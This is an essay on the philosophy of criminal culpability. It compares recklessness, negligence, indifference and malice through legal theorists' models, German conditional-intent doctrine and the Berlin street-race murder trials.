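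Alexander and Ferzan also argue that nobody can say what a "reasonable person" would have noticed. If the reasonable person knows everything relevant, anyone who causes harm by mistake is at fault, and if he knows only what the defendant knew, nobody is ever negligent. They think any standard in between is arbitrary. Simons answers that the reasonable person starts with the defendant's beliefs but has the powers of attention and self-control that a community can fairly expect. That standard is vague, but Alexander and Ferzan are willing to let a jury decide whether a reason is good enough to justify a risk, which is also a vague question.

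The argument from control faces a more serious difficulty. In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* (2010), the legal philosopher Alec Walen points out that a callous person usually thinks she cares about others as much as she should. She can no more change that belief at the moment of acting than the parents can remember the bath. If lack of control excuses the parents, it should excuse her too, and then hardly anyone is culpable. Alexander and Ferzan say in a footnote that they can only assert their belief that people are culpable for misjudging the strength of a justification, but not for mistakes of fact. Asserting it is not enough, because their whole theory depends on this distinction.

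*Recklessness and Responsibility* (Albuquerque, 2024) offers a more modest defence of the awareness requirement, based on the idea that nobody is to blame without a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This argument does not require all fault to be of one kind.

### Yaffe's measure of concern

Yaffe agrees that what matters in unintended harm is how little the agent cares about other people's interests. But he treats awareness as evidence of this, where Alexander and Ferzan make it a condition of fault. His model gives the value that an agent sees in an act. If the gain to the agent is certain, the model comes to this:

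value of the act = gain − (a × w × q × harm)

Here *w* is the weight the agent puts on harm to others (Yaffe writes it as *s*), and *a* is how much he attends to that harm, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). He acts if the value is above zero.

For a driver on the bend who attends fully to the risk, the value of overtaking is 5 − (w × 0.02 × 1,000), or 5 − 20w. This is above zero only if w is less than 0.25, so if he overtakes, he must care less than a quarter as much about harm to strangers as about his own time. If he sees the headlights and still overtakes, w must be below 0.005. This is how Yaffe explains why knowledge is worse than recklessness when everything else is equal.

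If the driver pays no attention to the danger, *a* is 0 and the harm drops out of the sum, however much he cares, so his overtaking is not direct evidence of *w*. But caring also affects what people notice. A doting parent sees the danger to his own child on a climbing frame far more vividly than the same danger to the other children. A failure to notice can therefore be a sign of not caring, unless something else explains it. A traveller may take somebody else's identical suitcase without being at all selfish if an airline employee has put the traveller's name tag on it. Yaffe thinks comparing a defendant with a reasonable person is a way to rule out such explanations. Once those are ruled out, negligence shows that the defendant cared less than he should have, but not how much less, which is why it is normally a lesser fault than recklessness.

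Yaffe also defends the word "substantial". Suppose an act brings the agent a gain of 1 and risks a harm of 101 to others. If he put the risk at 1 per cent, he need only have valued other people's interests very slightly less than his own. If he put it at 2 per cent, he must have given them less than half the weight he gave his own. A jury cannot tell those two estimates apart. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the risk is around 50 per cent, since anyone who takes that risk must be extremely selfish. Now suppose a man draws a round from a bag of 999 blanks and one live round, and fires it at someone's head. Yaffe would not convict him of recklessness, because although he may be as selfish as many reckless people, nobody can be confident of it. This is a good reason for caution in court, but it does not show that taking small risks is less culpable.

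### The drunk traveller

Yaffe built the model to explain the rule on drunkenness. A traveller who has been drinking on the plane takes someone else's suitcase from the carousel, believing it is his. Under that rule he counts as reckless, though he saw no risk. If a flight attendant had secretly put vodka in his soda, he would have been just as oblivious, but the law would not have treated him as reckless. Yaffe asks why the way he became drunk should make his state of mind worse. The rule also seems to count the drinking twice. A court first compares him with a sober person and finds him negligent, then raises this to recklessness because he chose to drink.

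Yaffe's answer is that the decision to drink is further evidence about how much the traveller cares. Someone who gets drunk knowing that he may harm others cares less about them than most people do. His later failure to notice whose suitcase he was taking shows that his concern was below the acceptable minimum. Yaffe adds the earlier shortfall to the later one, and concludes that the traveller cares as little as some reckless people do. This works only under five conditions:

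- When he decided to drink, he was aware of the harm he might later risk.
- He had no adequate justification for getting drunk.
- The drink did not make him care significantly more about others than he had when sober.
- His failure to notice still counts as negligence once the effect of the drink on his attention is taken into account.
- The harm he risked when drunk falls within the range of harms he risked by drinking.

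The rule would therefore be unjust to someone who got drunk alone in front of the television, with no reason to expect company, and then poisoned a visitor by mistaking the poison for vodka. It would also be unjust to a party guest who swallowed a strange pill because he foolishly took it for a sweet.

Adding the two shortfalls is questionable. A man might both drink too much on the plane and forget to check the label because he cares a little less than he should. Adding would then count the same small shortfall twice, which Yaffe set out to avoid.

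### A killer and a builder

Suppose a man shoots at a neighbour he hates, from so far away that he believes he has a one in a hundred chance of killing him. A builder leaves out a steel brace to save money, believing that this creates the same chance of killing a neighbour. If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of each act is 10 units, given what each man believes. The brace would have cost the builder the equivalent of 5 units.

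Alexander and Ferzan consider both men reckless but the gunman much worse. They would ask a jury to decide whether a defendant's reasons were evil, antisocial, trivial, decent or good enough to justify the act. Since the risks are the same, only the men's reasons can make one worse than the other. The reasons also explain why the builder's choice might have been acceptable if the brace had cost 50, while the gunman's hatred could not justify his shot.

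The theory handles some intentional killings better than existing law does. Ferzan (2012), in *Plotting Premeditation's Demise*, contrasts a man who pushes a boy off a bridge into a river out of sheer cruelty with a man who killed his suffering, terminally ill father. The push is unplanned, but a North Carolina court upheld the son's conviction for first-degree murder, the gravest kind. Both men killed on purpose, but the son had a decent reason, even if it was not good enough, while the man who pushed the boy had an evil one.

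Critics object that the gunman differs from the builder in more than how little he cares. Ingram draws on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who distinguishes a lack of good will from ill will. Someone who lies to a friend to get out of a baby shower and see a film lacks good will, because they fail to respond to a reason against lying. Iago shows ill will when he strikes a man to make him suffer, since that suffering is what makes the blow wrong. If the gunman had no concern at all for his neighbour, the neighbour's death would not matter to him, but it matters a great deal. Yaffe recognises the difference and limits his model to harm that the agent does not intend.

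If the neighbour survived, the gunman might well reload, but the builder would be relieved. In *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing, and the Case for Revising Criminal Law's Mens Rea Hierarchy*, the legal scholar Antill calls the gunman's persistence a commitment to "track the harm" and considers it the best argument for ranking purpose above recklessness. Antill nevertheless rejects the ranking. A woman who kills an abusive partner because she sees no other escape acts on purpose, but she would have taken another way out if she had found one. The police officer Derek Chauvin, who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes, had other ways of arresting him and did not use them. Antill thinks the woman may show more concern for life than a callous officer who never meant to kill. If so, the gunman's hatred sets him apart from the builder more than his purpose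 does.

Alexander and Ferzan can accept all this and reply that hatred is a very bad reason, since their theory doesn't limit bad reasons to selfish ones. But the reply works only if hatred counts against the gunman, not if it just fails to count in his favour. If hatred had no weight, his act would fall short of justification by 10 units and the builder's by 5. A builder who took a one-in-ten risk to save the same money would fall short by 95, and would count as far worse than the gunman, even though the gunman was trying to kill.

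Giving hatred a large negative value corrects that ranking but creates another problem. Simons imagines two people who want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range, while Kim fires from across the room for more of a challenge, believing she has a 30 per cent chance of success. Simons doubts that Kim is significantly less culpable. But if hatred matters so much that the odds hardly count, a man who strolls through a crowd hoping someone will bump into him and get hurt becomes a serious criminal. Alexander and Ferzan accept that even careful driving is reckless if the driver is on her way to commit a murder. The theory can put the gunman below the builder, but only by treating the wish to harm as a special kind of reason, which is close to what the critics wanted. In the 2012 article, Ferzan herself lists at least six factors in culpability, including whether a killer identified with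 the wrong or was utterly indifferent to it.

The theory also gives the reckless driver and the indifferent driver on the bend the same degree of fault, because they estimated the risk to be the same and took it for the same reason. What either would have done if sure of a crash does not affect the calculation. Sarch (2023), in *Too Objective for Culpability*, defends the principle that fault should match the disregard an act shows, not all the disregard that moved the agent. This leads to a similar result because, although the indifferent driver cares far less about the people in the other car, overtaking on an apparently empty road takes no more disregard than the reckless driver has.

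## The view that indifference is a fault of its own

Many people would nevertheless judge the indifferent driver more harshly than the reckless one. Antony Duff and Kenneth Simons have each developed an account that could explain why. Both hold that caring too little about other people is blameworthy in itself, and that a court cannot measure it by asking only what the agent believed.

### Recklessness without awareness

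In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), Duff argues that a person can sometimes be reckless about a risk he hasn't noticed. He begins with people who knowingly cause harm, and asks whether they are culpable because they chose the harm or because they were willing to let someone else be harmed to get what they wanted. If blame depended on choice, a person could be reckless only about risks he had noticed. Duff argues that it depends instead on the person's attitude to other people.

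Duff calls the attitude practical indifference, and it need not involve any feeling. A man who is unmoved by his neighbour's troubles has done nothing that concerns the law, but his indifference becomes practical when it shapes an action that harms or endangers her. Like Greenberg, Duff thinks that a driver can be aware of a danger without putting it into words, and he adds that this awareness shows in how she drives. If a jury can infer her awareness from the pattern of her conduct, it can infer indifference in the same way.

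Duff's main example is a Scottish case, *Miller and Denovan*. During a robbery, Miller hit a man on the head with a piece of wood, hard enough to kill him. If Miller was so intent on the robbery that he never thought the blow might kill, then on the orthodox view he was not reckless about the man's life. Duff replies that Miller failed to notice the danger because he cared nothing for the man's life, so the failure counts against him. He compares Miller to a bridegroom who forgets his wedding while in the pub with friends, and whose bride will hardly think better of him because he forgot.

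The House of Lords had reasoned similarly in *Sheppard* (1980), a case about the wilful neglect of a child. Lord Diplock said that a parent who did not realise the child needed a doctor could still be guilty if he failed to realise it because he did not care.

Duff objects to Diplock's later rule in *Caldwell* because he thinks it convicted everyone who missed an obvious danger. He thinks jurors should ask whether anything other than indifference could explain why a person who acted like that failed to notice the danger. Duff considers Faulkner, the sailor who burned his ship while stealing rum, grossly negligent but not reckless. The fire endangered Faulkner's own life, which makes it easier to believe that he did not think of the risk. Duff believes that a jury could not be confident whether Caldwell himself was reckless.

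An orthodox lawyer may object that this makes recklessness just a severe kind of negligence. Duff admits that the difference is partly one of degree. But a negligent person is inattentive to what she is doing, while a reckless person is indifferent to the particular people she endangers.

Duff's inference from not noticing to not caring is still too quick in some cases. Duff says that the bridegroom could not have forgotten the wedding if he had cared at all. Yet the parents who forgot that they had left their child in a filling bath may have loved the child dearly. People can forget what matters most to them, especially when something else absorbs them. The inference is much stronger for Miller, who did not have to remember anything, because the danger lay in the blow he was striking. Even so, Greenberg would deny that Miller accepted a risk he had not noticed.

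### What the standard ranking leaves out

Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, objects more broadly that the Model Penal Code's four levels, apart from purpose, concern only what the agent believed or should have believed, and neglect what the agent wanted and cared about. Simons argues that beliefs are often a poor guide to blame. A manufacturer that studies the dangers of a design and slightly misjudges the balance is less culpable than one that does no research because it wants to rush the product to market, even though the careful firm knows more. Someone who expects to drive 700,000 miles in a lifetime can predict at least one accident that damages another person's property, but that knowledge does not make her a criminal.

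Two people with the same knowledge can also deserve very different amounts of blame. In an example that Simons adapts from the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein, a woman burns down her own house for the insurance money, knowing that someone asleep inside will die. She knows the sleeper would leave within an hour, but she doesn't want to wait. Simons compares her with an arsonist who must start the fire now or lose the chance. Both kill knowingly, so the Code treats them as equally culpable, but the impatient arsonist is worse because she sacrifices a life to avoid an hour's delay.

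Simons calls her attitude culpable indifference, a lack of proper concern for the rights and interests of others. It comes in degrees, unlike the indifference of someone who does not mind whether to watch television or go for a walk. He also requires the attitude to have affected what the agent did. In an earlier essay, *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), he imagines a driver who backs out of his driveway without looking, runs over a child and laughs. The laughter is despicable, but Simons would not punish the driver for it because it had no effect on the driving.

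Simons rejects the idea of expressing culpable indifference as a single number, like the weight *w* in Yaffe's model. If a decent citizen gives an innocent person's death a weight of 10,000 and two killers give it 100 and 10, the killer who gives it 10 is not necessarily the more culpable. Simons's counterexample is a torturer who beats his victim for pleasure and tries to keep him alive to prolong it. The torturer cares more about his victim's survival than many murderers do, yet he is at least as culpable as they are. Simons concludes that culpability also depends on factors such as the agent's aims, alternatives and relationship to the victim.

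The example rules out a single number for the victim's death, but it is consistent with separate weights for different harms, because the torturer gives some weight to the victim's death while being attracted by the victim's pain.

### Two meanings in American law

Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is normally manslaughter, but it becomes murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The drafters had reduced mental states to four levels, but they needed something more to define murder. American courts have applied this test, or the older idea of a "depraved heart", to people who fire into an occupied house or play Russian roulette with someone else.

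They did not define the phrase. They wrote in their commentary that people who kill purposely or knowingly show this same indifference, so a reckless killer who shows it should be treated like them. Simons objects that a purposeful killer has committed himself to the death, which is different from giving it too little weight. He reports that in practice many courts consider several features of the case, including whether the defendant meant to put someone in danger, acted from cruelty or greed, or tried to reduce the risk.

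Scots law has a similar category, "wicked recklessness", which Duff would limit to attacks. He imagines two drivers who speed towards a pedestrian. One wants to frighten him, and the other is in a hurry. Both hope the pedestrian will jump clear but know that he may not. If the pedestrian dies, Duff would convict only the first driver of murder, because putting the pedestrian's life at risk was part of that driver's aim.

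In American prison law, "indifference" has a much weaker meaning. The Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and officials violate that ban if they show "deliberate indifference" to a serious danger to a prisoner. The Supreme Court defined the phrase in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), in which Dee Farmer, a transgender woman held in a federal prison for men, sued officials after another prisoner beat and raped her. The Court held that an official is deliberately indifferent only if he knows of an excessive risk to a prisoner and disregards it. An official who should have noticed the risk but didn't does not meet this standard, though a jury may infer that he knew of the risk because it was obvious. An official who responds reasonably is not liable even if the prisoner is harmed.

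This is essentially recklessness as criminal law understands it, as the Court acknowledged. An official who worries about a prisoner's safety but does nothing to protect her is deliberately indifferent. If he despises prisoners so much that he never wonders whether they are safe, he is not deliberately indifferent, although Duff would say that he shows practical indifference. Deliberate indifference therefore requires no more than ordinary recklessness, whereas extreme indifference makes a reckless killing murder.

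### The certainty test and its German origin

Simons has considered two ways to define culpable indifference more precisely. One is to compare the agent's conduct with that of an ideal person who has proper concern for others. This is vague, because people disagree about what such a person would do. The other is to consider whether the agent would have taken the risk even if he had been more confident that harm would follow. The extreme version is the certainty test, which considers whether he would still have acted if he had been sure of the harm.

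In Yaffe's model of the blind bend, a driver takes the one-in-fifty risk only if *w* is below 0.25, and goes ahead when sure of a crash only if *w* is below 0.005. A driver with a *w* of 0.1 is therefore reckless but not indifferent, while one with a *w* of 0.001 is both.

The German criminal lawyer Reinhard Frank proposed the test, still known in Germany as Frank's formula, in 1890. He needed it because German law has no category of recklessness. German courts recognise only intention and negligence, and negligence is criminal only where a statute says so (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf 2021, *Developments in German Criminal Law*). A person who foresees a possible death and goes ahead counts as an intentional killer if he accepts that the death may happen, a state of mind called *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent. If he trusts that it will not happen, he is guilty only of conscious negligence.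 The Model Penal Code would call him reckless in both cases.

Under Frank's formula, an agent acts intentionally if he would still have acted had he been certain that the side effect would occur. Frank later expressed this as a thought the agent might have, "Whatever happens, I will act." In 1930 Karl Engisch proposed a different standard, known as the indifference theory, based on the agent's actual attitude. A person intends a possible side effect if he welcomes it or does not care whether it happens, but not if he finds it unwelcome and hopes to avoid it.

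German courts go further than Engisch and can find conditional intent even when the result was unwelcome, as long as the agent recognised the danger and resigned himself to it. A racer who would hate to kill anyone but has resigned himself to the possibility therefore intends the death in the courts' sense, though not in Engisch's.

### The Berlin street race

Whether two men who raced through central Berlin had committed murder depended on this distinction. On the night of 31 January 2016, they met at a red light and agreed to race along the Kurfürstendamm, a busy shopping street. They drove about 3.4 kilometres and ran several red lights. One of them entered a junction at at least 160 km/h, where the limit was 50, without a clear view of the crossing road. He hit a car that had a green light and killed its driver.

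In 2017 a Berlin court sentenced both men to life imprisonment for murder, finding that they had accepted the possibility of a death. Davaanyam and colleagues report that German scholars disagreed sharply about the verdict. Supporters compared the race to Russian roulette, because the drivers could not have stopped for a car they could not see. Opponents thought the thrill of the race had left the men unable to think about the danger, and pointed out that someone who expects to win a race expects to reach the finish. After the crash, the driver who had hit the other car kept asking how this could have happened.

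In March 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, quashed both convictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, the court held that the events described by the Berlin judges did not support a finding of intentional killing. The Berlin judges had placed the decisive moment at the entrance to the last junction, when the men were already going too fast to avoid the crash and had nothing left to decide.

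Another difficulty was that the drivers had also endangered themselves. Bohlander (2019), in *Murder by Dangerous Driving*, explains that the Federal Court will not infer from dangerous driving alone that a driver accepted that someone might die, especially when he knows that he is also at risk. A driver who wants to live, and knows that a crash could kill him, probably trusts that there will be no crash. The Berlin judges had assumed that the men felt as safe in their heavy cars as in a tank, but the Federal Court found no basis for this.

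The argument does not apply to a driver who is willing to die. In a Hamburg case that Bohlander discusses, a drunk man fleeing the police in a stolen taxi drove into oncoming traffic at nearly 100 miles per hour and killed a passenger in another taxi. The trial judges found that he did not mind being killed himself, and in January 2019 the Federal Court upheld his conviction for murder.

A second Berlin trial again ended in life sentences for both racers (The Local, *Berlin car racers sentenced to life in prison*, 2019). DW reported that in June 2020 the Federal Court upheld the conviction of the man who had hit the other car. This time, the Berlin judges had explained why he thought a crash would be much less dangerous to him than to someone crossing his path. The Federal Court quashed the other man's conviction because an agreement to race is not an agreement to kill. A third trial convicted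 him of attempted murder in 2021.

Conditional intent does not require a driver to want an accident, though according to Fromm, a German lawyer, some critics thought the 2020 ruling implied that it does. A more serious criticism, made after the first trial, is that a racer who accepts a possible death at a red light has the same state of mind whether or not a car appears. If so, everyone who finishes such a race without a crash is guilty of attempted murder, though prosecutors had treated most of them as traffic offenders.

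The drivers' own danger may show that they trusted in a good outcome, but it does not show that they cared about anyone else. A racer who gave strangers no weight at all would still brake to save himself if he were sure of a crash that would kill him too, and Frank's formula would then clear him of intending a stranger's death. To measure his concern for others, the certainty test would have to consider what he would have done if only they had been in danger. The Berlin judges came close to this in the second trial, when they compared the danger the driver saw to himself with the danger he saw to others.

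### Judging people by a choice they never made

The certainty test depends on a choice that the agent never faced. The indifferent driver on the bend did not see headlights, so nobody can check what he would have done if he had. If a court punishes him for that hypothetical choice, it seems to punish his character.

Simons accepts that the test needs limits. He would not punish people just for being disposed to do something worse, so their indifference must be connected to what they actually did. He adds that connecting the usual mental states to a person's conduct raises similar problems. He notes that the legal scholar Alan Michaels would limit punishment for wilful blindness to people who would have acted the same way with full knowledge. Under that limit, a smuggler who would have refused the job if he had looked in the box would not be convicted of knowingly carrying drugs.

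Duff avoids the test by looking at Miller's conduct. On his account, a jury can see Miller's indifference in the blow, without imagining a different robbery. But Duff also says that Miller would have noticed the danger if he had cared about his victim, which is also a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. Duff's account still has the advantage of starting from something Miller did.

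Duff also argues that the defence "I would have stopped if I had thought harm probable" does not always work. Suppose a roofer throws debris into the street, realising that someone might be below but thinking it unlikely. If he would have stopped had he thought an injury probable, Duff regards him as closer to negligence than to utter disregard for others. The same defence does not help a man who realises that a woman may not consent to sex and goes ahead because he thinks she probably does. Duff holds that her consent should be part of what the man is trying to do, so his willingness to risk acting without it already shows contempt for her.

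German critics of Frank noticed early on that the test can fail for a simpler reason. A person might have held back only out of self-interest. In Lacmann's example of 1911, a man at a fairground bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand without hitting her. He would not shoot if he were sure of hitting her, because he would lose the bet. The test clears him, although her safety may mean nothing to him. It would also clear Simons's torturer of murder, because he would have stopped if he had been sure that the next blow would end his pleasure.

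### The rescuer with a strong reason

The certainty test can also wrongly classify someone as indifferent. Suppose a driver overtakes on the bend because her five passengers will die unless she reaches the hospital in time. If each life is worth 1,000 units, she stands to gain 5,000 and would go ahead even if she were sure of causing a crash that did 1,000 units of harm. She therefore meets the test for indifference, even though she gives harm to strangers its full weight.

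Simons and Duff would both first consider whether the rescuer's risk was justified. Simons uses indifference to grade conduct that is already unjustified, and Duff requires the indifference to be seriously culpable by a standard that does not depend on the agent's own opinion. At odds of one in fifty, the rescuer's expected harm is only 20 units, so her risk is justified and neither would need to ask whether she was indifferent.

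A little algebra shows how much this helps. Let G be the gain from an act, H the harm it may cause and *q* the agent's believed probability of that harm. If the agent's estimate is correct and the court values the gain as he does, the risk is unjustified when G is less than *q* × H. The agent would act even if sure of the harm when G is more than *w* × H. Putting the two together:

w × H < G < q × H, so w < q

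Anyone who takes an unjustified one-in-fifty risk and passes the certainty test therefore gives others less than a fiftieth of full weight, which is close to complete indifference. But if he thought the harm 90 per cent likely, passing shows only that his *w* was below 0.9. For example, someone whose reason is worth 850 units is not quite justified in taking a 90 per cent risk of a harm of 1,000. With a *w* of 0.8, he would go ahead even if sure of the harm, because he would count it as only 800. He would be classed as indifferent under the test, although he cares about others nearly as much as he should.

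*Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law* (Antill, 2025) uses a different test to distinguish him from a callous agent, which is whether the agent would have looked for and taken a harmless alternative, even a burdensome one. This test, too, concerns a choice the agent may never have faced, but in some cases the alternative was real and the agent turned it down, as the arsonist did when she refused to wait an hour.

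## The view that malice and indifference differ in what the agent wants

Several moral philosophers distinguish indifference from malice by what the agent wants. An indifferent agent lacks a decent person's desire that others not be harmed, while a malicious agent wants them to be harmed, which a decent person does not. The arsonist who refused to wait an hour had nothing against the person asleep in her house, and would have been no worse off if the sleeper had woken and walked out. Someone who hated the sleeper would have been disappointed.

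The idea owes much to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which described resentment as a reaction to other people's ill will or indifference towards us. Strawson thought people demand some goodwill from everyone they deal with. Contempt and spite both fall short of that demand, and he mentions them together without saying how they differ. His main concern was whether believing in determinism should make people give up resentment altogether. Alvarez, in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*, warns that later writers have often distorted the essay. The theory of desire that others have built on the quality of will is mostly their own.

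### Wanting something for its own sake

Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) uses an example to separate ill will from a lack of good will. Jeanne makes a rude remark that hurts Joseph's feelings. If she comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time and has never met anyone who minds, the hurt is an accident. If she has had a long day and relieves the tension by saying whatever comes into her head, although it will obviously upset him, she lacks good will, because his feelings should have stopped her and did not. If she enjoys making people suffer and wants to hurt him, she has ill will. Wanting to make someone suffer is opposed to morality in itself, but wanting to let off steam is not, since on another day it might do no harm.

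Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder turned this into definitions in their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*. Good will is an intrinsic desire for the good or right, and ill will is an intrinsic desire for the bad or wrong. Moral indifference is the absence of an intrinsic desire for the good or right. According to Badhwar's *Comments on In Praise of Desire* (2016), they use "intrinsic desire" to mean a desire for something for its own sake. A commuter's desire for a bus ticket is not intrinsic, because he would happily do without one if the bus were free.

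A hired killer can intend a death without intrinsically desiring it. Suppose a client offers him £20,000 to kill a stranger. He follows the man for a week, fires, misses and fires again. Like the man who ran over his uncle for the inheritance, he acts purposely but wants the death only for the money. If the client called off the job and let him keep the fee, he would go home. Arpaly gives killing for profit as an example of profound indifference. In Yaffe's model, the killer's weight on harm to others (*w*) is close to zero, and a malicious killer's is below zero.

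The example also weakens the argument that persistence sets the purposeful killer apart. Antill thought the best reason to rank purpose above recklessness was that the purposeful agent is committed to "track the harm", but a paid killer tracks it as persistently as a man with a grudge. The difference is that the paid killer would stop if the death no longer earned him money, whereas the man with a grudge would stop if he no longer hated his victim.

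Malice can also exist without any intention to harm. A surgeon who loathes her patient may operate as well as she can, to protect her reputation, and still hope that he dies during the operation. She wants his death for its own sake but never tries to bring it about. An agent can therefore have either malice or the intention to harm without the other.

A malicious person need not think of what he wants as wrong, either. Someone who wants another person to suffer has ill will even if he has never thought about whether suffering is bad. This follows from the same reasoning that Arpaly applies to good will. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim is a Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, yet he deserves no credit, because her ethnicity is morally irrelevant. Huckleberry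 Finn, by contrast, believes that he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. On Arpaly's reading, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, so he acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one.

Arpaly holds that, for the same wrong, ill will is normally worse than a lack of good will. A malicious person can still be better than an indifferent one. A manager who likes to unnerve his staff has some ill will, but he is a much better man than someone who would kill for money.

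Indifference also comes in degrees, which defining it as an absence of concern tends to hide. Arpaly describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book. It is freezing outside and she wants to finish her novel before her birthday, so she does not go to the post office. She feels guilty about it and would never break a more serious promise. Mary cares about her friend, but not very much, and most people who treat others badly are probably more like her than like the hired killer.

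A single number also can't distinguish indifference from conflicting desires that cancel out. A man may love his brother and also envy him enough to enjoy his failures. If the two desires are equally strong, the brother's misfortunes neither attract nor repel the man on balance, so his *w* is zero. An indifferent stranger who never thinks about the brother also has a *w* of zero.

### Milo's kinds of wrongdoing

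Aristotle suggested that there are two basic types of immorality, wickedness and moral weakness. In *Immorality*, Ronald Milo (1984) argued for at least six. According to Barry's *Wickedness Redux*, Milo mainly distinguishes people who believe that what they are doing is wrong from people who do not. The table applies Milo's types to a factory owner who pours solvent into a river that a village drinks from.

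| Type | Does the owner think it wrong? | His state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Perverse wickedness | No | Thinks it right, because the villagers deserve no protection |
| Moral negligence | No | Knows that poisoning people is wrong but does not realise that he is doing it |
| Amorality | No | Has no moral principles about such things |
| Moral weakness | Yes | Had resolved to stop but gives in to temptation |
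| Preferential wickedness | Yes | Would rather not do wrong but wants the money more |
| Moral indifference | Yes | Does not care that it is wrong |

Moral negligence in this sense differs somewhat from legal negligence because it need not involve fault. Barry points out that the mistake may be innocent, for example if a competent chemist had told the owner that the drums contained water.

Milo (1998), in *Virtue, Knowledge, and Wickedness*, described wickedness as a defect of character that often makes a person prefer to do what he admits is wrong. Such a person usually has some concern for others, but less than he should, and his desire for something like wealth outweighs it. His *w* is between 0 and 1, which is far from malice. None of the six types requires anyone to want harm. An owner who poured the solvent to make the villagers ill could belong in several rows of the table, because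 he might think they deserved it, know it was wrong and prefer it anyway, or not care whether it was wrong.

Milo's types therefore describe an agent's attitude to morality, while malice and indifference in the sense used here describe his attitude to other people. A smuggler who does not care at all about right and wrong, and so is morally indifferent in Milo's sense, may still be unable to bear seeing anyone hurt. Lillehammer (2017) complains in *The nature and ethics of indifference* that discussions of the subject are often confused about who is indifferent, to what, and in what way. These distinctions matter in practice, because the smuggler's neighbours have much less to fear from him than from a man who respects every rule he knows but cares for nobody.

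### Whether anyone can want harm as such

A long tradition in philosophy holds that people want only what seems good to them in some way, a claim known as the guise of the good. Gregory applies it to actions, so that people want to do something only if they think there is some good in doing it, and lists Thomas Aquinas, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson among its supporters. If they are right, malice can look impossible, because a person who wanted to harm someone would really want some good that he saw in it.

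Augustine's theft of some pears is a famous apparent counterexample to the thesis. He stole them with friends as a boy, and wrote in his *Confessions* that he had loved the wrongdoing itself. The fruit had no attractive colour or flavour, and according to *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, the boys knew from the start that they could get much better pears. But Augustine also wrote that he would not have stolen them alone. Defenders of the thesis can say that he saw something good in his friends' company, or in the thrill of breaking a rule.

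They say the same about Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who declares "Evil, be thou my good". Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, traces the modern debate to Anscombe's remarks on this line in *Intention*. Anscombe thought that even Satan must be able to say what is good about evil, and suggested he could answer that by choosing it he keeps his will free and refuses to submit. Barry also doubts that Satan wants evil for its own sake. Satan's envy of God, wounded pride and despair of winning explain his rebellion in the poem without any love of wrongdoing as such.

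David Velleman replied in "The Guise of the Good" (1992) that a Satan of this kind would still be a lover of the good. He complained that the agent in much philosophy of action "is, let's face it, a square", who does nothing on purpose unless he sees some value in it. Velleman thinks the ability to act is too general to require so narrow an outlook. According to Orsi's reconstruction in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams made a related objection that wanting something doesn't require the "extra step" of thinking of it as good. Someone can want to kick a vending machine without having any opinion about whether kicking it is good.

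The guise of the good is the claim that people always think that what they want is good. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker appealed to ordinary experience, including perversity, depression and accidie, an old monastic word for listlessness. Of these, only perversity directly threatens the guise of the good, because the perverse person seems to want a thing for its badness. Depression counts against the converse claim, that people always want what they think is good. A depressed woman may see clearly that it would be good to ring her friends and have no desire to do so.

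The dispute matters less for malice than it first appears. Malice requires wanting harm to another person for its own sake, and someone can want that while believing that the harm is good. For example, a man who poisons his neighbour's roses because he wants her to be miserable may think that she deserves it, or that her misery is delightful. The thesis is then true of him, and he is still malicious. The thesis rules out only a much stranger person, who wants the harm but sees nothing good in it.

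A defender might answer that the man wants his own pleasure, and that the neighbour's misery is only a means to it, as the death is for the hired killer. That is sometimes true. We could test it by offering him an actress who could imitate the neighbour's distress perfectly. The actress would do just as well if he wanted only an enjoyable spectacle. But if he turned her down because the real neighbour would still be happy, he wanted the misery itself, and his pleasure came from getting it.

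Some writers have reserved the strongest condemnation for people who do evil because it is evil. Immanuel Kant denied that human beings could be "devilish" in this sense, and John Silber objected that Kant's ethics therefore could not account for Auschwitz. Barry thinks Silber's example fails because the Nazis did not do evil for its own sake. Franz Stangl, who commanded the Treblinka death camp, said he acted to survive, and Hannah Arendt found that Adolf Eichmann had no motives beyond his own advancement. In Barry's analysis, an evil person can respond to moral reasons, willingly crosses lines that decent people will not cross, and feels none of the pain that decent people would feel in making that choice. This analysis does not require malice, and its last condition is close to indifference.

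Indifference raises a parallel problem about whether anyone can know that an act is cruel and not care at all. John McDowell holds that nobody can see a situation just as a virtuous person sees it and find no reason to act as virtue requires. If so, the callous person must be missing something. Milo replies that people can understand a concern without sharing it. Recognising a banana is enough to make someone who likes bananas want to eat it, but other people recognise it just as well and don't want it. Similarly, a cruel person can understand all of a kind person's reasons for calling an act cruel and not be moved by them. The comparison works only if recognising cruelty is like recognising a banana, which McDowell denies. But Mary's case makes Milo's position easier to believe. If someone can know that she is letting a friend down and care only a little, it is hard to see why she could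 not care less and less, until she did not care at all.

### Whether a person who cannot understand moral reasons is at fault

A definition of indifference needs a condition beyond the absence of a desire, one that picks out the agents whose lack of concern counts against them. Without that condition, floods and stones would count as indifferent because they have no desires, though nobody calls them callous.

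Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" suggest that the injury was consistent with proper goodwill, and they leave the agent as responsible as anyone else. "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" suggest that resentment is the wrong response to this agent in general. People then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see the agent as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. They cannot quarrel with him, though they may fight him. Strawson's examples of such people include the "moral idiot".

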